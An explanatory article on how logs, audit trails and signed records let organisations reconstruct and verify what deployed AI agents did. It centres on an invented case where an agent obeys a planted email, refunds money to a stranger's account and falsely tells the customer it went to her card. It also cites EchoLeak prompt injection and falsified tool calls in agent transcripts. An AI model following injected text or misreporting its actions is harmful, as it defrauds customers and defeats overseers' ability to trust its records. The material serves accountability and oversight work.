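# Operational logs and oversight documents for deployed AI agents: what they are for and how they are used

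## What the records of an AI agent are and who uses them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools that act on other systems. Companies run agents that write software, search documents, change bookings and answer customers. Because an agent acts on the world, the organisation that runs it needs to be able to find out later what it did and on whose behalf. The records for this include logs, which software writes automatically while the agent runs, and incident, risk and audit reports, which people write.

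Logs are much older than AI agents. Scarfone and Souppaya (2023), in *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define a log as a record of the events that occur within an organisation's computing assets. They write that organisations use logs to tune performance, record what users did and investigate malicious activity. Managing logs includes storing and disposing of them.

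Weak records may already be causing problems for companies that use AI agents in customer service. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, 74% of whom said they had shut down or rolled back such an agent. The leading reasons included exposure of customer data (31%) and a lack of auditability (16%). Sinch, which sells messaging services to businesses, commissioned the survey, so the figures are a rough indication at best.

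### The harness, the log and the transcript

A language model on its own only produces text. To do something outside the model, such as run code or send a payment, it makes a request called a tool call. AAIF's *agent observability what to track first*, a guide from an industry foundation, describes the tool call as the point where model output becomes action. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Many authors call it the scaffold or scaffolding. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* uses "harness" more broadly to mean "the full contract around the model", including instructions.

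The operational log is the time-ordered record that software makes automatically while an agent runs. The harness is the natural place to write it because it sits between the model and everything else. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several other bodies, lists what logs can hold: the model's inputs (instructions, user messages), its outputs (replies, tool calls), whatever the tools send back, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes.

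A transcript is the full text of one session. It may include the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, although some models and set-ups do not expose this. A trace covers much the same events but links each step to the step that caused it. AAIF describes it as a tree, with the run at the root, model calls and tool calls beneath, and a linked branch for any second agent. An audit trail is a log kept so that someone other than its keeper can check who did what, when and under whose authority. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) says such a trail should be tamper-evident, so that a reader can detect later changes, and should tie technical events to the human approvals behind them.

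Even a complete transcript can mislead readers about what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering article by the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may end its session by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. An airline passenger complained of a similar mismatch in August 2026. According to View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026), a post on a travel blog, Delta's AI Concierge told her that it had cancelled her outbound flight and that her return remained booked. The refund confirmation she posted listed both flights and showed that all 32,400 miles had been refunded. This is one passenger's account, and the blog's explanation is a guess that the agent may have described the change she wanted without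 checking what the ticketing system had done.

### A refund sent to the wrong account

In this invented example, a furniture retailer runs an agent that handles customer email. The retailer wrote the harness itself and rents the model from an outside company. The agent has tools to look up orders, read the mail filed under an order and issue refunds. A human supervisor must approve any refund above €500.

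On 3 March a customer writes that her dining table arrived cracked and asks for her €1,840 back. The session runs as follows.

1. The harness gives the model the customer's message, the retailer's instructions and a list of tools.
2. The model calls the order tool, which returns the price and the card she paid with.
3. The model calls the mail tool, which returns five emails. A stranger sent one of them, with the order number in the subject line so that the mail system would file it there. It reads like a note from the retailer's accounts department: the customer has changed banks, and refunds on this order go to a new account.
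4. In its chain of thought, the model writes that the customer has changed banks and that the refund should therefore go to the new account.
5. The model calls the refund tool with the order number, the amount and the new account number. The harness holds the call and shows a supervisor the order number, the amount and the reason, but not the account. She approves it after nine seconds.
6. The payment system transfers the money and returns a success code.
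7. The agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way to her card.

She waits, checks her statement at the end of the month, and complains on 9 April, 37 days after the payment.

### What is different about an agent

When an ordinary refund program pays the wrong account, an engineer can usually reproduce the fault by giving it the same order, because its rules are written in code. An agent given the same order may act differently each time. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts, which has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row.

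Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by running 15 models five times on each task, with the randomness setting at zero wherever the model allowed it. Agents able to solve a task often failed it on a repeat. From one run to the next they chose similar kinds of action but in a different order, which the researchers say complicates compliance auditing. In the customer-service test, which had 26 tasks at a simulated airline, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, although the newest models broke the rules much less often. The study used only two benchmarks and covers models only up to mid-2026. Still, a rerun of the retailer's 3 March session might well pay the right card. That would not explain the first run, and the original log is the main evidence of what happened in it.

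The reason for the payment is also partly in the text of an email and a sentence of the model's reasoning. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that intent often appears in the reasoning before it shows in any outside action, which makes this text valuable to an investigator. But Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) caution in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action.

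The other difference is authority. The payment system received a valid request from the retailer's service account, but four parties contributed to that request. A customer wanted her money, the retailer had given the agent a refund tool, a supervisor approved an amount, and a stranger with no authority supplied the account number. A payment log that names only the service account doesn't record any of their roles.

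### Logs and oversight documents

Software could have written every entry from 3 March without anyone choosing the words. After 9 April, people also write records, as when a support manager drafts an incident report and the risk team revises its assessment of the agent. These are oversight documents, which people write, or approve after software drafts them, to describe an agent's conduct or controls to a reviewer.

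Whoever writes a document chooses what to include. Suppose an incident report says, "A supervisor approved the refund in line with procedure." The log would confirm this, but someone who read only the report would not learn that the supervisor's screen omitted the account number. Ojewale and colleagues similarly note that model cards, the summaries developers publish about their models, are curated and static, and that staff often compile them by hand from internal notes. A log keeps growing, but it becomes so long that few managers or judges will read it.

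Some records combine machine-written and human-written entries. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose includes logged events as well as human decisions, such as approvals and rule waivers, each with its owner and reasons. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include a redacted extract of the log, and that the company keep the complete version for investigators who ask for it.

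### Six users of one record

The table lists who would want the records of the refund. The time spans are rough estimates for this case, not legal minimums.

| User | Question | Record needed | How soon | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Why did the agent fail? | Full transcript with chain of thought; versions of model, instructions and harness | Hours to days | Weeks, until a fix passes its tests |
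| Security team | Is it still happening? | Searchable logs and traces from all sessions | Minutes | Months, since some attacks surface late |
| Manager | Did anyone authorise it? | The approval: who, when, and what the screen showed | Same day | Until the year's accounts close |
| Auditor | Did the control work? | Audit trail of all refunds above €500 | At the next audit | Years |
| Regulator | Did the company meet its duty? | Oversight documents, with the logs behind them | Days after a serious incident, or on request | As long as the law sets |
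| Customer's lawyer | Who is liable? | Messages to the customer, payment record, evidence of fault | Once a claim is likely | Until the time limit for claims passes |

The engineer has the most demanding question. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into flaws in the system, conditions in its surroundings, and errors in how the agent handled its input. The refund has a possible cause of each kind: the harness passed outside email to the model without marking it as such, the order file contained a stranger's email, and the model accepted a claim in that email as fact. Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email with hidden instructions extract private data. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Outsiders could only list possible causes, because the public advisories left out the material needed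 to explain how and why Copilot complied: the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning.

The next step after diagnosis is repair. OpenAI describes a loop that begins with real traces, adds feedback from people and models, turns that feedback into tests and ends with proposed changes to the harness. Anthropic's article includes an example test for a refund agent. It requires an identity check, a refund of no more than 100 and a confirmation to the customer, and then checks for a refund with the status "processed". It does not check which account receives the money, and the retailer would now want to add that check.

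One search for the stranger's account number across all sessions since February is more useful to the security team than a close reading of step 4.

The approval entry matters most to the manager. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, that audit logs should record the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the decision. With those fields, the retailer could show that the supervisor approved a call containing the new account number. To show that she never saw the number, it would also need a log of what the harness displayed to her.

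An auditor cares less about this one refund than about how the €500 rule was applied over a whole year. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. An auditor might find an approval before every large payment and still not know whether nine seconds of attention achieved anything. The regulator faces a related problem. For high-risk systems, which probably don't include a refund agent, the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging in one article and effective human oversight in another. *Agentic process evidence* stresses that logging and oversight are separate duties.

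The customer's lawyer may need very little of the record. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline in February 2024 to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars to a passenger whom its chatbot had told about a bereavement-fare policy that did not exist. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. On that reasoning, the retailer is responsible for the message in step 7, whatever the chain of thought contains. However, the decision does not bind courts elsewhere, and a dispute over the payment could involve the model's supplier or a bank, which would make the transcript much more important.

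### Why the needs conflict

Engineers want detailed data quickly and have little use for most of it once the fix works. Auditors can manage with fewer fields, but they want the fields and their format to stay the same all year, and they want assurance that nobody has altered the records. A team that changes its log format with each weekly harness update may find its own work easier, but its records become harder to audit.

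Keeping less data protects privacy better. The 3 March transcript holds the customer's name and address, her correspondence and a bank account number. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that logging must be selective, and access to logs controlled, because they may contain sensitive user data. But if the harness masks account numbers before writing the log, a leak does less damage and the security team can no longer run its search. Ojewale and colleagues propose a compromise in which the audit trail holds redacted summaries and hashes (short codes computed from the content, which change if the content changes) and points to fuller logs under stricter access. This makes the trail easier to keep for years, but leaves open how long to keep the fuller logs.

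Litigation risk, like privacy, is a reason to keep records for less time. Suppose the chain of thought in step 4 had also noted that the sender's address did not belong to the retailer. The engineer and the customer's lawyer would probably both consider that the most useful line in the file. A company that expects claims therefore has a motive to keep such text only briefly, within the legal limits on deletion.

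Model developers' retention periods reflect some of these pressures. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero data retention, an agreement under which the developer does not store their inputs and outputs by default. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that companies extend when an incident needs investigation, and longer storage from the start for agents that handle purchases or financial decisions. A company can extend the period only if it learns of the incident before the records are deleted. If the retailer had kept no transcript of its own and relied on a supplier with a 30-day default, the supplier would have deleted the text of the 3 March session a week before the customer complained.

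## What a log must capture for an agent's action to be reconstructed

Suppose the retailer had kept its own log of the 3 March session, and an engineer opened it on 9 April to find out why the call that sent €1,840 to a stranger's account happened. Besides the payment log, she would need the text the model received, the request it made, the checks that let the request through and the payment system's response.

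### One step, from input to effect

An agent session is a loop in which the result of each tool call becomes part of the model's next input. Step 5 of the refund session, in which the model called the refund tool, was one pass through this loop.

A language model retains nothing between calls, so on each pass the harness sends it the whole working text again: the retailer's instructions, the list of tools, the customer's message, the order data and the five emails. The log must record this text as the model received it, because a harness may shorten or rearrange material before sending it. Ezell and colleagues describe a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it receives only some of the terminal's error messages. Someone who compared the full terminal output with the agent's code would wrongly conclude that the model had overlooked the missing messages. The log should also label each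 piece of input with its source. Without a label such as "external sender", an engineer could mistake the stranger's email for a note from the accounts department, as the model did.

The log must also record which versions of the model, harness, instructions and tools produced the answer. A harness often requests a model by a general name, which the supplier can point to a newer version at any time. *Agentic process evidence*, a logging proposal from the software company JFrog, therefore has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep a change log for each new model version and for the harness, so that investigators can check whether a recent update introduced the fault.

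The model's answer contains the tool call and, if the supplier exposes it, the model's reasoning. If the supplier withholds the reasoning, the log should note that, since an empty field could also mean that the capture failed. The log should record the tool's name and every argument, because a summary such as "Refund tool called for order T-20417" would leave out the one argument that mattered.

The log should next record the €500 check, including the rule, the values compared and the result, even when the refund passes. If the harness logs only the refunds it holds, an auditor who finds no entry for a €480 refund cannot tell whether the refund passed the check or the check never ran. The approval entry should include what the supervisor's screen displayed as well as her decision.

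The payment system then returns a success code, which shows that it accepted the request, and a payment reference, which the retailer can use to find the transfer in the bank's records. Those records are the best evidence of where the money went. Ezell and colleagues also recommend logging a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. For the refund, this would include the payment details on file for the order.

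The following record of step 5 uses invented identifiers.

| Field | Entry for step 5 | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Session and time | S-118, 3 March, 10:42:07 | Which events belong together, and in what order? |
| Preceding event | Result of the mail tool | What led to this call? |
| Acting for | Refund agent, for the retailer, on a request from the customer | Under whose authority did the agent act? |
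| Input | Instructions, tool list, customer's message, order data, five emails (one external) | Where did the account number come from? |
| Versions | Model requested, model that answered, instructions, harness | Did an update cause the fault? |
| Reasoning | Customer has changed banks, so refund goes to new account | Did the model rely on the email, or pick the account for another reason? |
| Tool call | Refund, order T-20417, €1,840, account ending 4471 | Did the agent or the payment system choose the account? |
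| Policy check | Over €500, so hold for approval | Did the check run? |
| Approval | Supervisor 12, approved after 9 seconds; screen showed order, amount, reason | Could she have noticed the new account? |
| Tool result | Success, payment P-88213 | Did the payment system report a problem? |
| Outside effect | Bank record: €1,840 credited to account ending 4471 | Did the money move, and to whom? |

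Some gaps in the log would lead the engineer to fix the wrong problem. If the log lacked the text of the emails, she would see an account number that isn't in the order data. She might decide that the model had made it up and add a test for invented numbers, while the retailer's mail system kept filing strangers' emails under customers' orders.

### Telling the causes apart

The framework proposed by Ezell and colleagues is a way to choose between explanations like these. It groups causes into system, contextual and cognitive ones, and each group requires somewhat different evidence.

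System causes lie in the training data and feedback, the training method, the developer's standing instructions or the harness. In May 2025, for example, xAI's Grok chatbot brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone modified its instructions. A conversation log might include the new instructions, but an investigator would need the change log to see that they were new. Logs from harness components, such as input filters, also help identify system causes.

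Contextual causes lie in the task, the tools or the information available at the time. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history before giving advice. When it exceeds the number of lookups the service allows, it gives generic advice instead. Someone who saw only the replies might conclude that the model had got worse, but the tool's error entries would point to the lookup limit. The information relevant to contextual causes includes user prompts, outside material such as web pages and emails, and nearly all the information about tools: their versions, documentation, access requirements, state and errors.

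Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. Ezell and colleagues use the term for visible flaws in an agent's output, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person. In the refund session, the model read the email but misjudged what it was. Ezell and colleagues would probably class this as an error of understanding.

The model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps can be relevant to all three groups. A company that deletes reasoning text first, because it is bulky or embarrassing, loses one of the most widely useful parts of the log.

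Some evidence never enters the log. If a browser agent's log consists of screenshots, the log may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. The retailer also has no access to its supplier's training data. To test a suspected flaw in the model, investigators may need to rerun the session with the same model version and settings. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers provide secure access for this, either on their own premises or through a special interface.

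EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that let a malicious email extract private data, shows the limits of what outsiders can reconstruct without such records. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could determine that Copilot's harness had failed to filter out the malicious input or stop the harmful output, but not why, because the harness's design is not public. They knew that an attacker could place instructions in an inbox that Copilot read, but had little information about which emails would work. They also could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

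Clearer marking of outside text could help if the first account is correct, while the second might require changing the model's training or blocking the output. Outsiders also could not judge how much risk remained after Microsoft's fix without documentation of the old defences and the patch. The case is only weak evidence for the framework because Ezell and colleagues did not have the full logs, so they could not test whether the logs would have settled the question.

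Public incident databases usually lack the information needed to reconstruct an agent's action. Ezell and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor draw on news articles, which rarely contain logs or details of the system.

### Where to capture the record

Software can write the record in the harness, at a proxy or in the system on which the agent acts.

The harness can record the most, including the reasoning and the policy check. *Agentic process evidence* describes two ways to collect this material: subscribing to events the harness emits, often through connection points called hooks, or reading the transcript it keeps. But the harness can record what happens in an outside system only from the replies it receives. If the agent starts a script that keeps sending requests after the tool call returns, the harness may log the start of the script but none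 of the requests.

A proxy is a server between the harness and the model or tools that copies what passes through. It suits a company that has bought an agent whose harness emits no events. For the refund, a proxy could record the full input to the model and the arguments of the refund call. It would not record what the supervisor saw on screen, because the harness displays that itself, or calls to any tool that runs on the same machine without using the network. Every collector records only the calls that reach it, so JFrog's paper warns against treating the absence of a record as a pass.

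The third place is the target system, which for the refund is the payment system. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that each service write its own record of the request as it arrives, so that an auditor does not have to rely on what the agent reports. Their paper is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Individuals can submit such drafts, and the drafts have no standing as standards. A record made by the payment system would show the stranger's account number even if the harness had logged something else. It would not show why the agent chose that account, because the payment system never received the emails or the reasoning. If several agents share one service account, the record might not show which of them made the request. Kühlewind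 and Birkholz acknowledge that their design does not deal with a hostile service that refuses to record what happened.

The retailer would therefore benefit from logging payments in both the harness and the payment system, with the payment reference in both logs. Each log would contain information missing from the other, and an engineer could investigate any payment that appeared in only one.

Logs in widely used products can also have gaps. In August 2025 it became public that Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log had omitted some of the assistant's accesses to files. A company searching such a log for every access to a confidential document could get an incomplete list with no sign that anything was missing. A separate log in the file store might reveal the omission if the store identified the assistant's reads.

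### Identity and authority across several agents

Many agents pass part of their work to other agents, sometimes in other companies. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Each agent's log might show a valid request and a successful reply. Unless someone can connect the three logs, the user cannot find out which agent departed from her request, or whom to ask for a refund.

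The draft proposes four types of record. Interaction records contain prompts, replies and approvals. Action records contain what an agent did, captured at the point where the action took effect. Delegation records show who gave authority to whom, what it covers and any limits, such as an expiry time. Authorization transition records show each change in permissions, including approvals, expiry and withdrawal. All four carry a common trace identifier and a reference to an earlier event. Each action record also names the agent, the user it acts for and the chain of delegation between them. Later agents add themselves to the chain and may not remove or reorder the earlier names.

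A log should record each change to an agent's permissions because they can change during a session. In the draft's sample records, an agent creates a calendar entry at 10:00 with permission to write to the calendar, but another record with the same trace identifier shows the user extending its permission from reading to writing at 10:02. The discrepancy may be unintentional, but in a real log, an auditor would ask whether the agent had acted before the approval or whether an earlier grant had expired. If the log listed only the final permissions, the auditor would not see the discrepancy.

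Suppose the retailer's refund agent had passed the payment to a second agent at a payments company. A delegation record could show that the second agent was allowed to issue one refund of up to €1,840 on order T-20417. It should also include the permitted account, because otherwise the second agent could pay the stranger without exceeding its authority. The stranger would not appear in the delegation chain, because nobody delegated anything to him. His influence came through the text of an email, so only the log's input field would show it.

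Linked records also disclose information to the companies that handle them. A shared trace identifier can reveal roughly how large a workflow is, and the delegation chain can reveal who took part. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with an opaque identifier when a request leaves an organisation. An auditor would then need that organisation's help to connect the records inside it with those outside.

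### The formats now on offer

No settled standard covers all of this. The closest thing to a common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose conventions let different monitoring tools exchange data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines standard names for the details of an agent's operations. Each operation is a "span", or timed entry, in a trace. The conventions still have "Development" status. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on software vendor TrueFoundry's blog, that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had made no official release from it by 21 August 2026.

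Changes to an unfinished format can make old logs harder to search. Greptime (2026), another vendor, lists five versions that changed the generative AI conventions, including one that renamed the field for the model's supplier. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing logging software to keep producing the older version by default, so one company may hold records in both the old and new formats. A search using only the new field name would miss records that use the old one.

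The OpenTelemetry conventions are designed largely for monitoring. An entry for an agent call must name the operation and the model's supplier, and should include the agent's version, the conversation and the requested model where these are available. The instructions and input messages are opt-in, so a retailer that accepted the defaults would have a record that the model ran but not the stranger's email. The conventions also allow sampling, in which a company keeps only some of its traces. A sample can show that refunds have become slower, but it may well omit the session that a particular customer complained about.

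*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another individual draft submitted to the IETF, is based on what auditors need. Each record has eleven mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and version, the session, the type of action and its outcome. The model's name is optional. To protect privacy, the draft stores hashes of a tool call's arguments rather than the arguments. An engineer could not read the account number from the log and would need to get the original arguments from somewhere else. If she already suspected the account ending 4471, she could rebuild the arguments with that number and check whether their hash matched the one in the log. The outcome field would probably record the refund as a "success" because the payment system carried out the call, so an auditor who looked only at failures would miss it.

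JFrog's proposal addresses a different problem, how to trace a result back to the session that produced it. When a programmer or an agent saves a change to code, the version-control system creates a commit, a record of what changed and under whose name. A commit does not show which agent session wrote the code or which tools it used. In JFrog's design, software attached to the harness collects the session logs and, once the commit exists, creates a signed statement that names the commit and gives the hash of each log. A registry stores the statement and the logs. Before the code goes into use, a separate check blocks it if the statement is missing or a log no longer matches its hash.

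If a company learned that one of its agents' tools was malicious, for example, it could search for the sessions that used the tool and follow the link from each session to the affected code. Programmers often rewrite commits while they work, which would break the link, so the paper recommends waiting to record it until a commit reaches the company's main branch.

*Agentic process evidence* also applies the design to customer support, with a ticket number in place of the commit. A statement must include the ticket, the order number, an accountable owner and the result. The session log is optional because it may contain another company's secrets. A valid statement about the 3 March refund could therefore name an owner and mark the case as completed, but omit both the email and the account number. JFrog sells the kind of registry the design requires, and its paper describes the components but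 does not report on them in operation.

| Format | Status | Text the model received | What connects the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | In development; no official release by 21 August 2026 | Opt-in | Trace and conversation identifiers |
| Sharif | Individual draft, due to expire on 29 September 2026 | Optional hash | Session identifier and link to the previous record |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Individual draft of 7 September 2026 | Prompts in interaction records; text may be held elsewhere | Trace identifier, earlier event and delegation chain |
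| *Agentic process evidence* | Vendor's proposal of October 2026 | Full text in the session log, where kept | Hashes that tie logs to a commit or ticket |

A company that adopts any of these still has to decide whether to keep the full text. For an agent like the retailer's, the company would need to turn on OpenTelemetry's optional content recording or keep a separate transcript. It would also need to add its own fields for the approval screen and the bank's record.

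### What full inputs cost to store

Keeping the complete input to every model call uses far more space than the length of a session suggests. Developers measure text in tokens, which are pieces of text averaging roughly four characters in English. Suppose that an agent makes 200 model calls and that its input grows evenly to 100,000 tokens. Each call adds 500 tokens, so the first input has 500, the second 1,000 and the last 100,000. The total is

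500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 500 × 20,100 = 10,050,000 tokens.

Storing only what is new at each call takes 100,000 tokens, about a hundredth of what storing every full input takes. At four bytes per token, that is 0.4 megabytes per session instead of 40. A company that runs 10,000 such sessions a day would store 4 gigabytes a day instead of 400. For a session of n calls, storing every full input takes (n + 1)/2 times as much space, so the gap widens as sessions get longer. The last input alone, at about 400 kilobytes, would exceed Sharif's 256-kilobyte limit for a single record.

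Storing only new content works if the harness always adds to the end of the input. Many harnesses instead summarise or drop older text when the input becomes too long. An engineer who then joined all the stored pieces would get a text the model never received. She might find the stranger's email in that text and blame it for a decision the model made after the harness had removed the email.

A safer method is to store each piece of text once and keep, for every call, an ordered list of the pieces in its input. In the example, with one new piece per call and nothing dropped, the lists would contain 20,100 references. If each reference were a 32-byte hash, the lists would take about 640 kilobytes, more than the text itself, but the total would still be only about one megabyte, and less with shorter references. The company must be careful when it deletes old sessions, because if thousands of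 sessions refer to one stored copy of the retailer's instructions, deleting that copy with the oldest session would leave gaps in all the others.

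## How far the records can be trusted

When the engineer opens the log of the 3 March session on 9 April, it has been in storage for 37 days, and someone may have altered it. An entry may be missing because someone deleted it or because the harness never wrote it. An entry may also have been false from the start. The model's written reasoning may be unaltered since the session and still not explain why the model chose the stranger's account. Each problem needs its own remedy, and the cryptography behind "tamper-evident" logs mostly addresses later alteration.

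### Detecting a later change

The usual way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain. A hash function, H, always gives the same text the same hash, and for a modern function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with that hash. In a hash chain, software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the entry, h_(i-1) is the previous hash, and || means that the software joins the two end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0. Three entries from the refund session would give:

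- h_1 = H(h_0 || "mail tool returned five emails")
- h_2 = H(h_1 || "refund call, €1,840, account ending 4471")
- h_3 = H(h_2 || "supervisor 12 approved")

Suppose someone later edits the second entry so that it shows the customer's own card. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Hash stored on 3 March | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | b940 | 2fd8 |
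| 3 | 51aa | c603 |

Anyone who recomputes the chain on 9 April will find a mismatch at entry 2. Nobody changed entry 3, but its hash depends on entry 2's, so it no longer matches either. The check locates the first bad entry but can't restore the original text or identify who changed it.

Sharif's draft log format links records in a chain by storing in each one the hash of the complete previous record. Programs can write the same data with the fields in a different order, which would produce different hashes, so the draft prescribes one standard way of writing a record. A verifier recomputes every hash, confirms that each record refers to the one before it and checks that the timestamps never run backwards. Sharif puts the added time at about 2 milliseconds per record, including a signature, which is rarely long enough to justify leaving the chain out. A crash or a damaged disk can also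 break the chain, so a break does not prove fraud.

The method has a serious limit when one party keeps the whole log. The retailer could edit entry 2 and recompute every hash from there on. The new chain would end in c603 and pass all the checks. Only someone who had noted on 3 March that the chain ended in 51aa could tell that the log had been changed.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) describes the same gap in an open-source logging package written by Brian Kuan. His remedy is a witness, a party outside the operator's control that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. A witness run by the retailer would not reassure anyone else. Kuan has an interest in this argument because he hopes to fund his work by selling a hosted witness service, but the argument is correct for any hash chain kept by one party.

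How often the witness receives a hash also matters. If the retailer sends one each midnight, it could still rewrite the morning's refund session undetected until then. Sharif recommends storing a hash of each finished session in a separate system that accepts only additions. This is particularly important in Sharif's format because each session has its own chain, so if a whole session disappeared, the other chains would remain intact and only the separate list of hashes would reveal the loss.

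### Showing one entry without handing over the log

A hash chain makes it awkward for an outsider to check a single entry. To connect the refund call to the latest hash, the customer's lawyer would need every later entry in the chain. If the retailer kept one chain for all its sessions, those entries would include other customers' records.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. For four entries:

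- A = H(H(e_1) || H(e_2))
- B = H(H(e_3) || H(e_4))
- root = H(A || B)

To prove that e_3 is in the log, the retailer gives the lawyer e_3, the hash of e_4, and A. The lawyer hashes e_3, combines the result with the hash of e_4 to get B, combines A with B, and compares the answer with the root the witness holds. The lawyer never sees the other three entries. The hashes the retailer supplies form an inclusion proof.

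Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so a proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂ n of them. A million is slightly less than 2²⁰, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The witness can use a similar calculation, called a consistency proof, to check that the retailer has only added entries to the end of yesterday's log.

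An inclusion proof ties one entry to a root that the witness received at a certain time, but it gives no information about other entries on the same refund. The retailer could therefore give the lawyer a valid proof of the supervisor's approval and leave out the email.

In the May version of their draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) assign the witness's job to a "transparency log", a service that adds signed records to a permanent sequence and returns a receipt for each. Once the service has issued a receipt, nobody can plausibly deny that the record existed in that form at that time. Because one service could be compromised, they suggest registering records with several and checking that their histories agree. A company can keep the text private by registering only a hash, but the registration still reveals that an interaction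 took place.

### What a signature adds

A digital signature identifies who made a record, which a hash alone can't do because anyone can compute one. The signer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the bank signs its record of the transfer, the retailer cannot alter that record without invalidating the signature.

How well a signature protects a record depends on who holds the signing key. In Sharif's format, records are signed with the agent's own key, so the storage system cannot change them undetected. But someone who took control of the harness could probably use that key to sign a false record. Kühlewind and Birkholz prefer a separate auditing service that signs with its own key. They argue that an agent that records itself can produce useful monitoring data, but cannot by itself give a third party evidence that nobody can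 later disown. They allow a company to run the agent and the auditing service on one host for convenience, but say it then needs an outside transparency log because the two might collude.

They also describe attestation, in which a record includes evidence of what software was running, and how it was configured, when the event occurred. This would help the retailer show that nobody had replaced its recorder with a modified one.

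*Agentic process evidence* explains that a valid signature shows that a particular signer produced a particular text. It does not show that the text includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true. Signing a record also does not prevent someone from deleting it. If the retailer signed an incident report that left out what the supervisor's screen showed, the signature would still be valid.

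### Finding missing entries

Consecutive numbering reveals deletions from the middle of a log, and the witness's count reveals deletions from the end. Neither helps if the software never recorded the event, as happened when Microsoft 365 Copilot accessed some files. A company can also have the harness write an entry every minute while it is running, so that engineers can tell a quiet hour from an outage.

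The main protection against deletion is to send each entry straight to separate storage, where the harness can add entries but not change or remove them. The agent should have no credentials for that storage and no access to the signing key. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should administer the storage. These protections matter more for an agent than for an ordinary program because an agent with a command line can often change any file that its account has permission to change. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Agentic process evidence* cites an independent review that found falsified tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the attack.

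Storage that accepts only additions makes mistakes harder to fix. If the harness logs an unmasked bank account number, the company may have a legal duty to remove it. Sharif's draft provides for a "tombstone", a record that replaces the deleted content and preserves the original's hash, so that a verifier can accept the break in the chain. An auditor can see that someone removed something, but has to rely on the company's account of what it was.

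A company has to compare its harness log with records from the systems the agent acted on to find events the harness never logged. Suppose the payment system lists 412 refunds from the agent's service account in March, and the harness log contains 409. Staff may have issued the other three through the same account, or the harness may have crashed between sending the calls and recording them, so someone has to look at each one. The company should also look for refunds that appear only in the harness log, since these may never have been paid.

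Comparing the harness log with another system's records works well for payments, because banks keep careful records, but badly for reads. If the agent opened a customer's file and the file store doesn't record reads, an auditor has nothing to compare the log with. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest noting in a record when supporting evidence for it is unavailable. An auditor then at least doesn't have to guess whether it is available.

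### Entries that were false when written

In step 7 of the refund session, the agent told the customer that the money was on its way to her card. The log records that message accurately, but the message was false, as was the sentence in step 4 about the customer changing banks. An investigator who took either as evidence of what happened to the money would look at the wrong account.

It helps to check which system had direct evidence of each fact. When an agent makes a payment, its only evidence is the success code it receives. Only the bank can confirm which account it credited.

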